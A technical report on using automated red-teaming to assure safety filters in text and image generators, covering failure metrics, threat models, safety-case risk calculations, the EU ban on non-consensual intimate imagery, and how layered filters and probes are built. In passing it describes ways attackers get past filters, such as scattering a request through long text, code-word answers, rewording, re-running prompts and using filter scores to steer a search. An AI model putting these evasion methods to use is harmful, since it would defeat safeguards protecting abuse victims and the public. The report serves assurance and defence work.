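# Automated red-teaming as assurance for safety filters in text and image generators

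## Safety filters, automated red-teaming and assurance

Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for inputs that make an AI system produce forbidden output. Companies that run text and image generators use it to test their safety filters, the components that block or alter requests or outputs that break a content policy. They often publish the result as a percentage, which others then rely on, such as businesses that build the generator into their own products.

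A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates anything, and an output filter checks the generated text or image before the user sees it. Many filters are classifiers, small models that sort their input into categories such as "allowed" and "violent". Some newer filters are large models trained to reason about a written policy.

### Filters and trained refusals

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise have written the answer. A filter is usually separate from that network, so its owner can retrain it, switch it off or use it with a different model without changing the generator.

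OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, reports safety results with and without the chat model's refusals. OpenAI turned thousands of adversarial conversations by human testers into an automatic test. With the prompt and output filters alone, the system avoided output that broke the policy in 95.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but also blocked more requests that the policy allows, and the score for avoiding such over-refusal fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts written to resemble real use, the refusals made almost no difference to safety (92.9% against 93.2% safe). A score for the whole product therefore combines the protection from the filters with the protection from the refusals, and a customer who takes only the filters doesn't get the latter.

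Text products also combine the two. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes models trained to be safe, plus classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden output past a system's safeguards. Many published jailbreaks target a model's training, with no filter in place. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested such attacks on systems with filters. Some of the attacks had reported success rates above 90% on models alone, but in most cases fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded against the filtered systems. This is good evidence that filters add some protection, but weaker evidence about attackers who know a filter is there, since attacks designed to look innocent held up better.

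### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image system first converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, is a diffusion model. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. The numbers from the prompt steer each step. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was also a diffusion model, but the company's 2025 generator is autoregressive, which means it builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. Generation involves chance, so the same prompt can give a different picture on a second run, and an output filter may block one picture and let the other through.

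A text generator's request and answer are both language, but an image generator's prompt filter checks words while the harm appears in the picture. A prompt with safe wording can therefore produce an unsafe image even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Li and colleagues looked for prompts that automatic detectors rated as safe but that still led to unsafe images. Even a filter that judged the wording perfectly would pass such prompts. Their method reached success rates between 56% and 63% on three open models.

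### The search loop

An automated search proposes an input, submits it to the system, scores the response, and uses the most promising attempts to produce the next round of inputs. It stops when it runs out of budget or has found enough failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step loop of this kind as the common structure behind most attacks that adapt to a defence, and includes human testers among the ways of running it. The automated versions differ mainly in how they produce the next input and how much of the system they can access.

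The scoring step needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In the *ART* system, a language model writes a prompt and the image generator generates a picture from it. A second model examines the picture and suggests how to change the prompt. The first model rewrites it and the round repeats. A group of detectors then judges every prompt and picture. The search needs only an ordinary user's ability to enter prompts and see images.

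Developers also use the term "automated red-teaming" more loosely. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI used it for a set of thousands of synthetic conversations generated from the company's own policies. The addendum describes no step in which the system's answers shaped the next batch. The scores were close to those from the human testers' conversations, which gave OpenAI additional confidence that its policies worked consistently. That conclusion is fair for breadth of topics, but the test doesn't show what a search that learned from each blocked attempt would have found.

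### Early history

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate Soviet threats. In computer security, the term came to mean authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition.

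People did most of the early red-teaming of language models by hand. The AI company Anthropic released 38,961 hand-written attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Earlier that year, Perez, Huang and colleagues had automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions written without any feedback drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, for a total of 18,444 failures. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for each offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions from that version contained the word "invisible". The search kept returning to one weakness, which shows that a high failure count can come from a single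 flaw while others go undetected.

The first well-known tests of an image filter were also manual. Stable Diffusion was publicly released in 2022 with an undocumented output filter, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how it operated in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same numerical space, to convert each finished image into a list of numbers. It compared that list with 17 fixed lists standing for forbidden concepts and blacked out the image if it came too close to any of them. The developers had published the 17 lists but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the words exactly and found close matches for the other two.

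All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did not block violence or gore. Modest rewording also got sexual images past it. The filter blocked some harmless pictures as well. A request for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit triggered it in 8 of 15 runs, while the same request with Joe Biden's name never did.

Programs soon took over from manual testers. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) automated the search for problem prompts in image generators, when nearly all such tools targeted language models. Some of this early work also tested safeguards other than filters. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) separates methods that detect and filter out forbidden content, the only kind this report calls safety filters, from methods that steer or retrain the generator so that it no longer draws that content.

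### Bypass rate, attack success rate and pass rate

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get an unsafe image out of a system with a prompt filter and an output filter.

| What happened to the attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| The prompt filter blocked it | 40 |
| It passed the prompt filter, and the image was harmless | 40 |
| It passed, the image was unsafe, and the output filter blocked it | 15 |
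| It passed, the image was unsafe, and the user saw it | 5 |

A filter's bypass rate is the share of attack attempts it fails to block, whatever the system then generates. Here 60 attempts got past the prompt filter, so its bypass rate is 60%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end with forbidden output shown to the user, here 5%. The pass rate is the share of attempts in which the whole system stays within policy, which is one minus the attack success rate, or 95%.

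All three figures describe the same test. A critic could truthfully report that 60% of attacks got past the prompt filter, and the vendor could truthfully report that the system is 95% safe. But 40 of the 95 safe attempts were safe because the generator happened to produce a harmless image. The output filter received 20 unsafe images and missed a quarter of them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives full counts from a real test of prompt and image filters. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated judge marked 685 of them as violations. The prompt layer would have caught 529 of these and the image layer 598. Together they would have caught 658, because the prompt layer flagged 60 that the image layer missed. Both layers would have missed the other 27, which is about 0.9% of all the images generated (the attack success rate) and gives a pass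 rate of 99.1%.

The card has a second row, for a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws, and the comparison is instructive.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged as violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both layers | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Pass rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |

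The pass rate is slightly better in thinking mode, although the filters missed three times as large a share of the violations. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures, so the filters had fewer bad images to catch. The remaining violations may also have been harder to recognise, in which case the filters did not get worse. The 99.2% figure measures the generator and its filters together, while the row above it measures the filters alone.

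A high bypass rate can overstate the risk. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared several attack methods on image systems with prompt filters and found that some often passed the filter but rarely produced an unsafe image, because the rewording that got the prompt through also removed what the generator needed to draw the forbidden content. The result of a bypass also depends on the generator. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that, of two commercial image models, Nano Banana Pro tends to turn an unsafe request into a milder picture, while Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking and tends to produce highly toxic images once an attempt gets past its filters.

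Each filter in a system has its own bypass rate, and the combination has another, so a paper that reports a single rate has to specify which one it is. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether image safety checks miss culturally specific harms, reports both the separate and combined rates. On one version of Stable Diffusion, 92.1% of the control prompts passed the prompt filter and 91.4% passed the image filter, but only 83.6% passed both.

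Terminology is not standard either. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, "pass rate" means the share of attacks that get past the filter, so a lower rate is better, whereas a higher rate is better as the term is used here.

### What assurance adds to testing

A developer who tests a filter to improve it can use any failure the tests find, and the exact failure rate hardly matters. An assurance claim, by contrast, is a statement about a system's safety, backed by stated evidence and made to someone who will rely on that claim. That person did not run the tests and cannot see what they left out, so those omissions matter as much as the score.

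In 2022, for example, application developers could see that Stable Diffusion came with a "safety filter", but the filter's failure to check for violence was undocumented. Rando and colleagues argue that this gap kept developers from judging the risk properly and adding stronger filters. Testing the filter only on sexual images might have produced a respectable score, but that score would not have helped a developer worried about gore in a children's app.

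Red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about a system's weaknesses, but people increasingly use it to produce rates, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They separate descriptive claims, which summarise the attempts actually made, from inferential claims, which extend the result to attempts nobody made. "95 of these 100 attempts stayed within policy" is descriptive, while "This filter is safe to rely on" is inferential and also a judgement about what counts as safe. More attempts narrow the error bound around a rate, but they do not fix a test that used the wrong attacks or a judge that misclassified the outputs. Perez and colleagues (2022) were careful to write that if no test case elicits harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

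OpenAI attaches similar limits to its own figures. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts run against two versions of the model produced an unsafe image that the filters would not have stopped. The card limits these findings to a fixed test set and to the model and safeguard configurations that OpenAI evaluated. For the next release, in November 2026, the company used 3,077 difficult prompts and reported 1.72% and 2.14%, according to Arab 48's *ChatGPT Gets New Tools for Creating and Editing Animated Images* (2026), an Arabic news report. OpenAI said that the overall differences from the previous version were not statistically significant, and that the results do not measure how often violating content reaches real users. The release also added animated images, in which the movement can break the policy even when every frame is harmless, so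 scores on still images would not measure these violations. OpenAI acknowledged that they remain hard to detect.

Whether a measured pass rate supports a claim about a deployed filter depends on which attacker the claim covers, how thorough the search for failures was, whether the judge detected them, and whether the deployed filter is still the version that was tested.

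## Stating the claim and the attacker it covers

The same red-team result can support very different claims about a filter. Here are four, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each needs besides the test itself.

| Claim | What it states | What it needs beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | A search with a stated budget got no forbidden output | A record of the searchers' skill, access and methods |
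| Bounded rate | On a stated kind of attempt, the system fails less often than a stated bound | Reason to think the tested attempts represent that kind, and that the judge notices failures |
| Cost to break | Getting forbidden output reliably costs more than a stated sum or time | Reason to think real attackers are no better equipped than the testers and cannot copy or buy a working method |
| Expected harm | Harm in use stays below a threshold | Estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success does |

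The no-failure claim is weak because red-teaming is much better at proving that a weakness exists than at proving that none does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot misuse a system because the developer's own team could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the team did. To compensate, the paper proposes giving the red team advantages that a real attacker lacks, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a filter with loosened thresholds. It also proposes keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

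Testers' motivation also matters. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that testers who own shares in the developer have a reason not to delay a launch, and that testers get bored. Automated testing avoids the boredom but can become repetitive, as when the question-writing model used by Perez and colleagues kept using the word "invisible". A million queries are therefore not much evidence if most were variations on one idea.

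The bounded-rate claim covers attempts beyond those tested, so it needs a large and representative sample. Even then, a low rate doesn't mean the filter is hard to break. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts raise it to 95%. A program can make 300 attempts quickly unless something other than the filter stops it, such as a request limit or an account ban.

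For the cost-to-break claim, testers measure hours of skilled work, query fees or the black-market price of a jailbreak. Only the first attacker has to spend that much time or money. Once somebody publishes a working method, everyone else only has to find and copy it, so the claim can suddenly become false without any change to the filter.

Only the expected-harm claim is directly about safety, and a red team can't supply most of the evidence for it. Shah and colleagues think that manual and automated red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

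### The threat model in three parts

All four claims are incomplete until the developer states which attacker they cover. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal definition of a threat model for jailbreaking, with three parts:

- **Success criteria**, a rule that takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the response counts as forbidden output and 0 if it doesn't.
- **A goal distribution**, which specifies the harmful requests that attackers want fulfilled and how often each one comes up.
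- **Conditions**, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The true attack success probability is the chance that an attack succeeds by these criteria, for a goal drawn from this distribution, under these conditions. A test only estimates this probability. The tester uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of prompts in place of the goal distribution, and either can be a poor substitute.

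A threat model for a text filter and one for an image filter might look like this.

| | Text filter: help with a chemical weapon | Image filter: sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | An answer about as correct and useful as the unfiltered model would give | A realistic picture that exposes an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's consent |
| Goal distribution | Questions from every stage of the work, in the proportions a novice would ask them | Requests that vary in the person depicted, the source photo, the language and the wording, in the proportions abusers would use |
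| Conditions | Little or no relevant experience, under $30,000, several weeks, access to published jailbreaks, and the risk of an account ban | An ordinary account, a photo of the victim, an evening to spare, and as many re-runs as the service permits |

The attacker in the text column is the "novice actor" of Clymer and colleagues. A developer who tested against that attacker could not use the result to support a claim about trained chemists or a government laboratory.

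The success criteria are hard to apply to both text and images. Judging a text output requires knowing whether the technical content is correct, because a confident answer full of errors may be no help at all. Judging an image requires knowing who the person in it is and whether they agreed. The picture itself may not contain that information, so the same picture can break the rule in one case and not in another.

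A test can mislead if its goals are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which its creators had sorted by the policy each supposedly broke. The adult-content prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. The creators had reported attack success rates above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models, a conclusion Chouldechova and colleagues consider misleading. Such a test would make a filter that correctly allowed the harmless requests look unsafe and give a perfect score to one that blocked everything.

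The claim's conditions have to include how many tries count as one attack. One jailbreak paper reported that its method succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an established method on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 tries at each goal and the established method had only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

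They then sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 prompts, with the wording unchanged, from the chat model Llama 2 7B at a setting that makes its output more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The prompts' creators had reported 31% for the same model with one answer each, but they used a different judge, so the comparison is only rough. The models tested had no filters, but the same arithmetic applies to any system whose answers vary. Someone who reads "5% attack success rate" needs to know whether it means 5% of tries or 5% of goals after many tries.

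### How many outputs it takes to do harm

A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, including ones that only come up when something goes wrong. One leaked answer may add little to what the novice could find in a library. Clymer and colleagues therefore define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm, and the filter should be judged on whether it can obstruct the whole project.

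For this reason, tests of text filters in dangerous technical fields often look for universal jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a function that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. The function must run automatically or be trivial for a person to carry out. An attacker who has one doesn't have to find a new way past the filter for each question. A text filter could fail on a fair number of isolated requests and still protect against attackers if each success took fresh effort. But a filter that very rarely failed on a long list of known attacks would offer little protection if one unlisted method worked on every question.

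A single intimate or abusive image does harm, so an attacker needs a method to work only once, on one victim. The attack success rate in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 was about 0.9%. If tries were independent and each had that chance, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. This figure is only an illustration, because real tries aren't independent and some goals are much harder than others. But it shows why an image test should report success per victim or per goal after a realistic number of tries, as well as success per image.

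Account bans are also less effective against abusive images than against weapons projects. An operator who notices a suspicious user in the first week of a two-month weapons project can still stop it, but banning someone an hour after they made an abusive image protects only later victims.

Whether a single output is enough to cause harm depends more on the type of harm than on the medium. A text generator can do harm with one sexual passage about a child, while someone running a propaganda campaign may need thousands of images. A developer has to define the unit of harm for each forbidden category, such as one output or a large set of outputs. A single pass rate averaged over all categories mixes these units.

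### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues at Redwood Research, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute developed the expected-harm claim into a full safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their top claim is that, given the assistant's safeguards, the expected large-scale harm from it does not exceed a threshold. They assume that the assistant would meaningfully help a novice if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

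The safeguards are prompt and output filters, trained refusals, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily retraining against newly found jailbreaks. The case covers all of these safeguards, not just the filters.

To measure the effort needed to evade the safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-team members then try to get the requests fulfilled, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. A curve that stayed flat for weeks and then rose steeply would suggest that the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

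Real bans would keep interrupting the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their record. To determine how much time to add, a separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Testers can't use illegal methods such as stolen identities, so experts adjust the estimate to account for them. The developer then combines the curves into a single trend and extrapolates it.

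An automated search uses queries and computing time. To fit it into this procedure, the developer would have to convert those into the days and money that a novice would spend to get the same result.

**Converting effort into harm.** Let p(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after t days of work with an unprotected assistant, and q(t) the chance with the protected one. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day, and E(r) the extra time that the red team needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The model then sets

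q(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q).

In other words, the safeguards don't change what a novice can achieve with r answers, only how long it takes to get them. Let a be the expected number of attempts that all novices together make in a year, D the expected damage from each success, and f(t) the distribution of how long people persist before they give up. The yearly risk is then

a × D × ∫ q(t) f(t) dt.

The developer does the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds.

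The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, and half of them give up after 30 days and half after 60. With an unprotected assistant, each makes five useful requests a day. The red team needed 14 extra days to get 80 requests fulfilled and 30 extra days to get 150. Without safeguards, 80 requests take 16 days, so with safeguards they take 30. A novice who works for 30 days with safeguards therefore gets as far as one who works for 16 days without them. Similarly, 60 days with safeguards equal 30 without.

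| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 60 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Protected assistant | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.14 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.30 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.04. Multiplying by the damage per success gives the expected yearly damage to compare with the threshold. The calculation doesn't use the pass rate, so a filter that blocked 99% of attempts and one that blocked 90% would get the same result if it took equally long to get useful answers past them.

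**Responding to new attacks.** The safety case also has to remain true after launch. The developer keeps the red team working, lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a real attacker could, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their projects. Responding within a month was therefore fast enough in the simulation, though they describe the one-month figure as arbitrary.

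Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that errors would overstate the risk. Letting testers choose the easiest requests is conservative, because a real attacker can't skip the hard steps. Paid specialists are also plausibly better at evasion than the average novice. The assumption that attackers make independent attempts is harder to make conservative, because in practice one skilled person can post a method that thousands of others use. The safety case relies on the continuing red team to notice such a leak quickly, and on the developer to act. If both failed in the invented example, yearly successes would rise from 0.14 towards 0.40.

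The estimates from outside the test are just as important. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt large-scale harm, how long they would persist, or how likely they would be to succeed. The safety case cites expert assessment for these numbers, for the choice of requests, and for the conclusion that no other route to harm matters. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift calculation as a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". They prefer an uncertain model to none, but warn that combining conservative guesses leads to false alarms and needlessly burdens developers. The model is useful for finding out which guess the conclusion depends on, but it can't show that a product falls below a precise threshold any more reliably than the experts can guess its inputs.

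They also accept that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. Making abusive images isn't a long project that safeguards can slow down, and a one-month response comes after the harm. A simpler estimate would multiply the number of malicious attempts by the share that succeed and the harm of each success. The attack success rate is a direct input to that estimate, but the developer also needs to know how many people try and how their attempts differ from those in the test.

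### What the EU ban requires of safeguards

For some images, the law now specifies part of the claim. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Article 5 of the AI Act contains the binding prohibition, and the recitals at the start of the amending regulation explain its intended scope.

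Recital 12 describes two cases in which a provider may not put a system on the market. In the first, the system is intended to produce such material. In the second, producing it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A general-purpose image generator would usually fall under the second case, so its legality can depend on its safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the same two cases in its summary, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

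The recital lists filters as one safeguard, along with cleaned training data, refusal training, usage restrictions, abuse detection and procedures for handling complaints. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The provider must take account of known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. If people report or observe that users have got around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

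Much of this corresponds to the three parts of a threat model. The success criteria are quite detailed. For intimate material, the depiction must be realistic and show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without valid consent. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish images or changes to the background of an existing intimate picture, but it does cover any edit that increases the exposure. The recital's conditions exclude attackers who have to make significant technical changes. The recital defines the goal distribution only as "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the provider has to work out what that includes.

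The recital doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a number of test attempts or a red-teaming method. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, and a bounded-rate claim under realistic conditions would be relevant. A statement that a small search found no failures would be much weaker support. Even a strong test result before launch would not satisfy the duty to correct problems that appear later. The recital also doesn't compare the product with a world without it, so the uplift argument that other tools already make such images doesn't obviously apply.

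Because image generation involves chance, an outcome may not recur every time, and the recital doesn't specify how often it must do so to count as "reproducible". It is also unclear whether switching off the filter in an openly released model is a "significant technical modification". For a model like Stable Diffusion, whose users can run and alter the code, the answer could determine whether a filter counts as a safeguard. The recital does allow corrective measures to depend on how the provider released the system, and specifically mentions open-source releases.

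Testing whether a generator can produce child sexual abuse material raises a separate legal problem, because a successful test could create illegal material. Under recital 13, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming that assesses compliance with it, where national law provides a "without right" defence. A tester therefore has to check the relevant country's law before running any search that could produce such images.

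National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

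## Mapping the filter's layers and the tester's access

How the developer arranges the filters determines what an attacker can reach. A request to a text product may fail at several points, and a tester who can see what happens at each point learns more than one who sees only the final reply.

### How the text layers fit together

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, treat a filtered text system as a wrapper around a language model. Let q be the request and m(q) the model's answer. A prompt filter gives the request a score f₁(q) between 0 and 1, an output filter gives the answer a score f₂(m(q)), and the developer sets a threshold for each, t₁ and t₂. The user receives

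m(q) if f₁(q) < t₁ and f₂(m(q)) < t₂,

and an empty reply otherwise. The model's trained refusals are part of m, so a forbidden answer has to get past the prompt filter, the refusals and the output filter.

Lower thresholds stop more attacks but block more legitimate requests, so a bypass rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply to the same filter at another. To compare filters fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until every system refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They call that rate impractically high, and it favours the defender.

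The earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had one filter for the prompt and another for the answer, and neither read the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in code words that made sense only next to the request.

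The replacement is an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then keeps checking the request and the answer together while the model writes. This version needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of filters, so Anthropic split the work into two stages.

The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads the generator's internal activity. For each token (a word or part of a word), the generator computes a long list of numbers, ψ. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

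p(harmful) = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here w and b are the learned values and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger a block. Probes add little computation because the generator has already computed ψ. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

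If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Anthropic ran this system alongside the real traffic of its chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

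In a two-stage design like this one, the first stage only decides whether the second one runs, so an attack that the probe misses has already succeeded, whereas with two filters in a row it would have to get past both. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives. Two independent filters in a row with those rates would let through 0.1% of attacks. The two-stage system would let through 6.9%, the 2% that the probe missed plus 5% of the other 98%. The developer can compensate by setting the first threshold very low, since a false alarm there only uses some computing time. A tester still needs to know which arrangement is in use before combining the rates.

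The probe also ties the filter to one generator, because a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity gives meaningless results on a model whose internal activity differs. Developers also have to test the software that connects the layers, because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. A test of the classifiers alone would miss these bugs.

### How the image layers fit together

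An image system needs one more ingredient, chance. Let p be the prompt, including any picture the user uploads, and let z stand for the random noise that differs from run to run. The generator produces the picture x = G(p, z). The prompt filter F₁ and the output filter F₂ each return 1 to block and 0 to allow. The system returns

- a refusal if F₁(p) = 1,
- a refusal if F₁(p) = 0 and F₂(x) = 1,
- the picture x otherwise.

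The chance that one attempt succeeds is therefore

(1 − F₁(p)) × P(x is forbidden and F₂(x) = 0),

where the probability is over z. If the prompt filter gives the same answer every time, re-running a blocked prompt gains nothing. Re-running an allowed prompt gives the output filter a new picture to judge each time, and the attacker needs only one mistake.

The stack that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has this structure plus an extra layer. A language model first checks the request against the content policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image system. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and pictures going into the generator together, because an innocent photo and an innocent instruction can combine into a malicious edit. The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Since one model does both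 of the last two checks, an error in how it applies the policy could affect both.

OpenAI also uses reasoning models and human reviewers to check past conversations for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the filters around that video generator scan the prompt, frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. To test them, OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which has no trained refusals and so should give the filters more forbidden material to catch. It then passed the outputs to the production filters. The resulting scores measure the filters rather than the whole product.

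Text and image filters also differ in when they can act. An image filter can block a picture before the user sees any of it. A text filter that checks the answer as it appears may let the user see the opening of a harmful answer before blocking the rest, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that an attacker could piece together such openings from several tries.

### The ladder of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. Black-box testers can send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box testers also get limited access to classifier responses and some of the model's internal values. White-box testers get full access, including to the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. McKenzie and colleagues add a second scale that distinguishes testers who can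 query each layer separately, those who can see only which layer blocked a request, and those who see only the final reply.

More access can only help a searcher, who is free to ignore it. Write V(A) for the highest success rate that any search could reach with access A. If the tester has at least as much access as the attacker, then

V(attacker) ≤ V(tester).

A test measures the success rate r of one search, and r can't exceed V(tester). If that search was close to the best possible and still failed, an attacker with less access would fail too. The failure of a poor search shows little, whatever access the tester had.

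When the tester has less access than the attacker, any break the tester finds is still valid evidence, because the attacker could do the same. But if the tester fails to break the filter, the attacker might still succeed by using the extra access.

| The tester has | A break shows | A failure to break shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | A weakness exists, though outsiders may be unable to find it | The most, if the search was competent, because ordinary users have much less to work with |
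| Filter scores | Anyone who can get scores from this filter could find the weakness | Good evidence about users who see only refusals |
| Allow-or-block answers from each layer, or knowledge of which layer blocked | The product is vulnerable if it reveals the same information | Some margin over users who see one uniform refusal |
| Allow-or-block answers from the whole system | An ordinary user with the same number of tries could succeed | Evidence about ordinary users, with no margin |
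| No queries while preparing the attack | An attacker could arrive with a working method and give no warning | Very little, since the attack may have suited some other filter |

Most current outside evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The testers therefore have roughly the same access as a paying customer. Any margin of safety in their results has to come from greater skill, more time or a larger budget.

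**Weights and gradients.** Rando and colleagues had the weights and gradients of Stable Diffusion's output filter and used them to recover the forbidden concepts behind its 17 lists. Gradients are most useful against a filter that checks something the attacker controls directly, such as the request or an uploaded photo. An output filter is harder to attack because the attacker can influence the answer or picture only through the generator.

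**Filter scores.** A score shows whether a blocked attempt came close to passing, so an automated search can improve through a long series of failures. The open text filter *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence value so that an application can block clear cases and send doubtful ones to human review. An operator can keep those values internal and show users only a refusal. If the developer later changes the threshold, the tester can use stored scores to recalculate the filter's bypass rate on the recorded attempts.

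An allow-or-block answer carries much less information than a score, so a search usually needs more queries when the tester sees only the filter's decision. With images, the answer to the same prompt also varies from run to run, so a tester who tries each prompt once will miss some bypasses and record others that are hard to reproduce.

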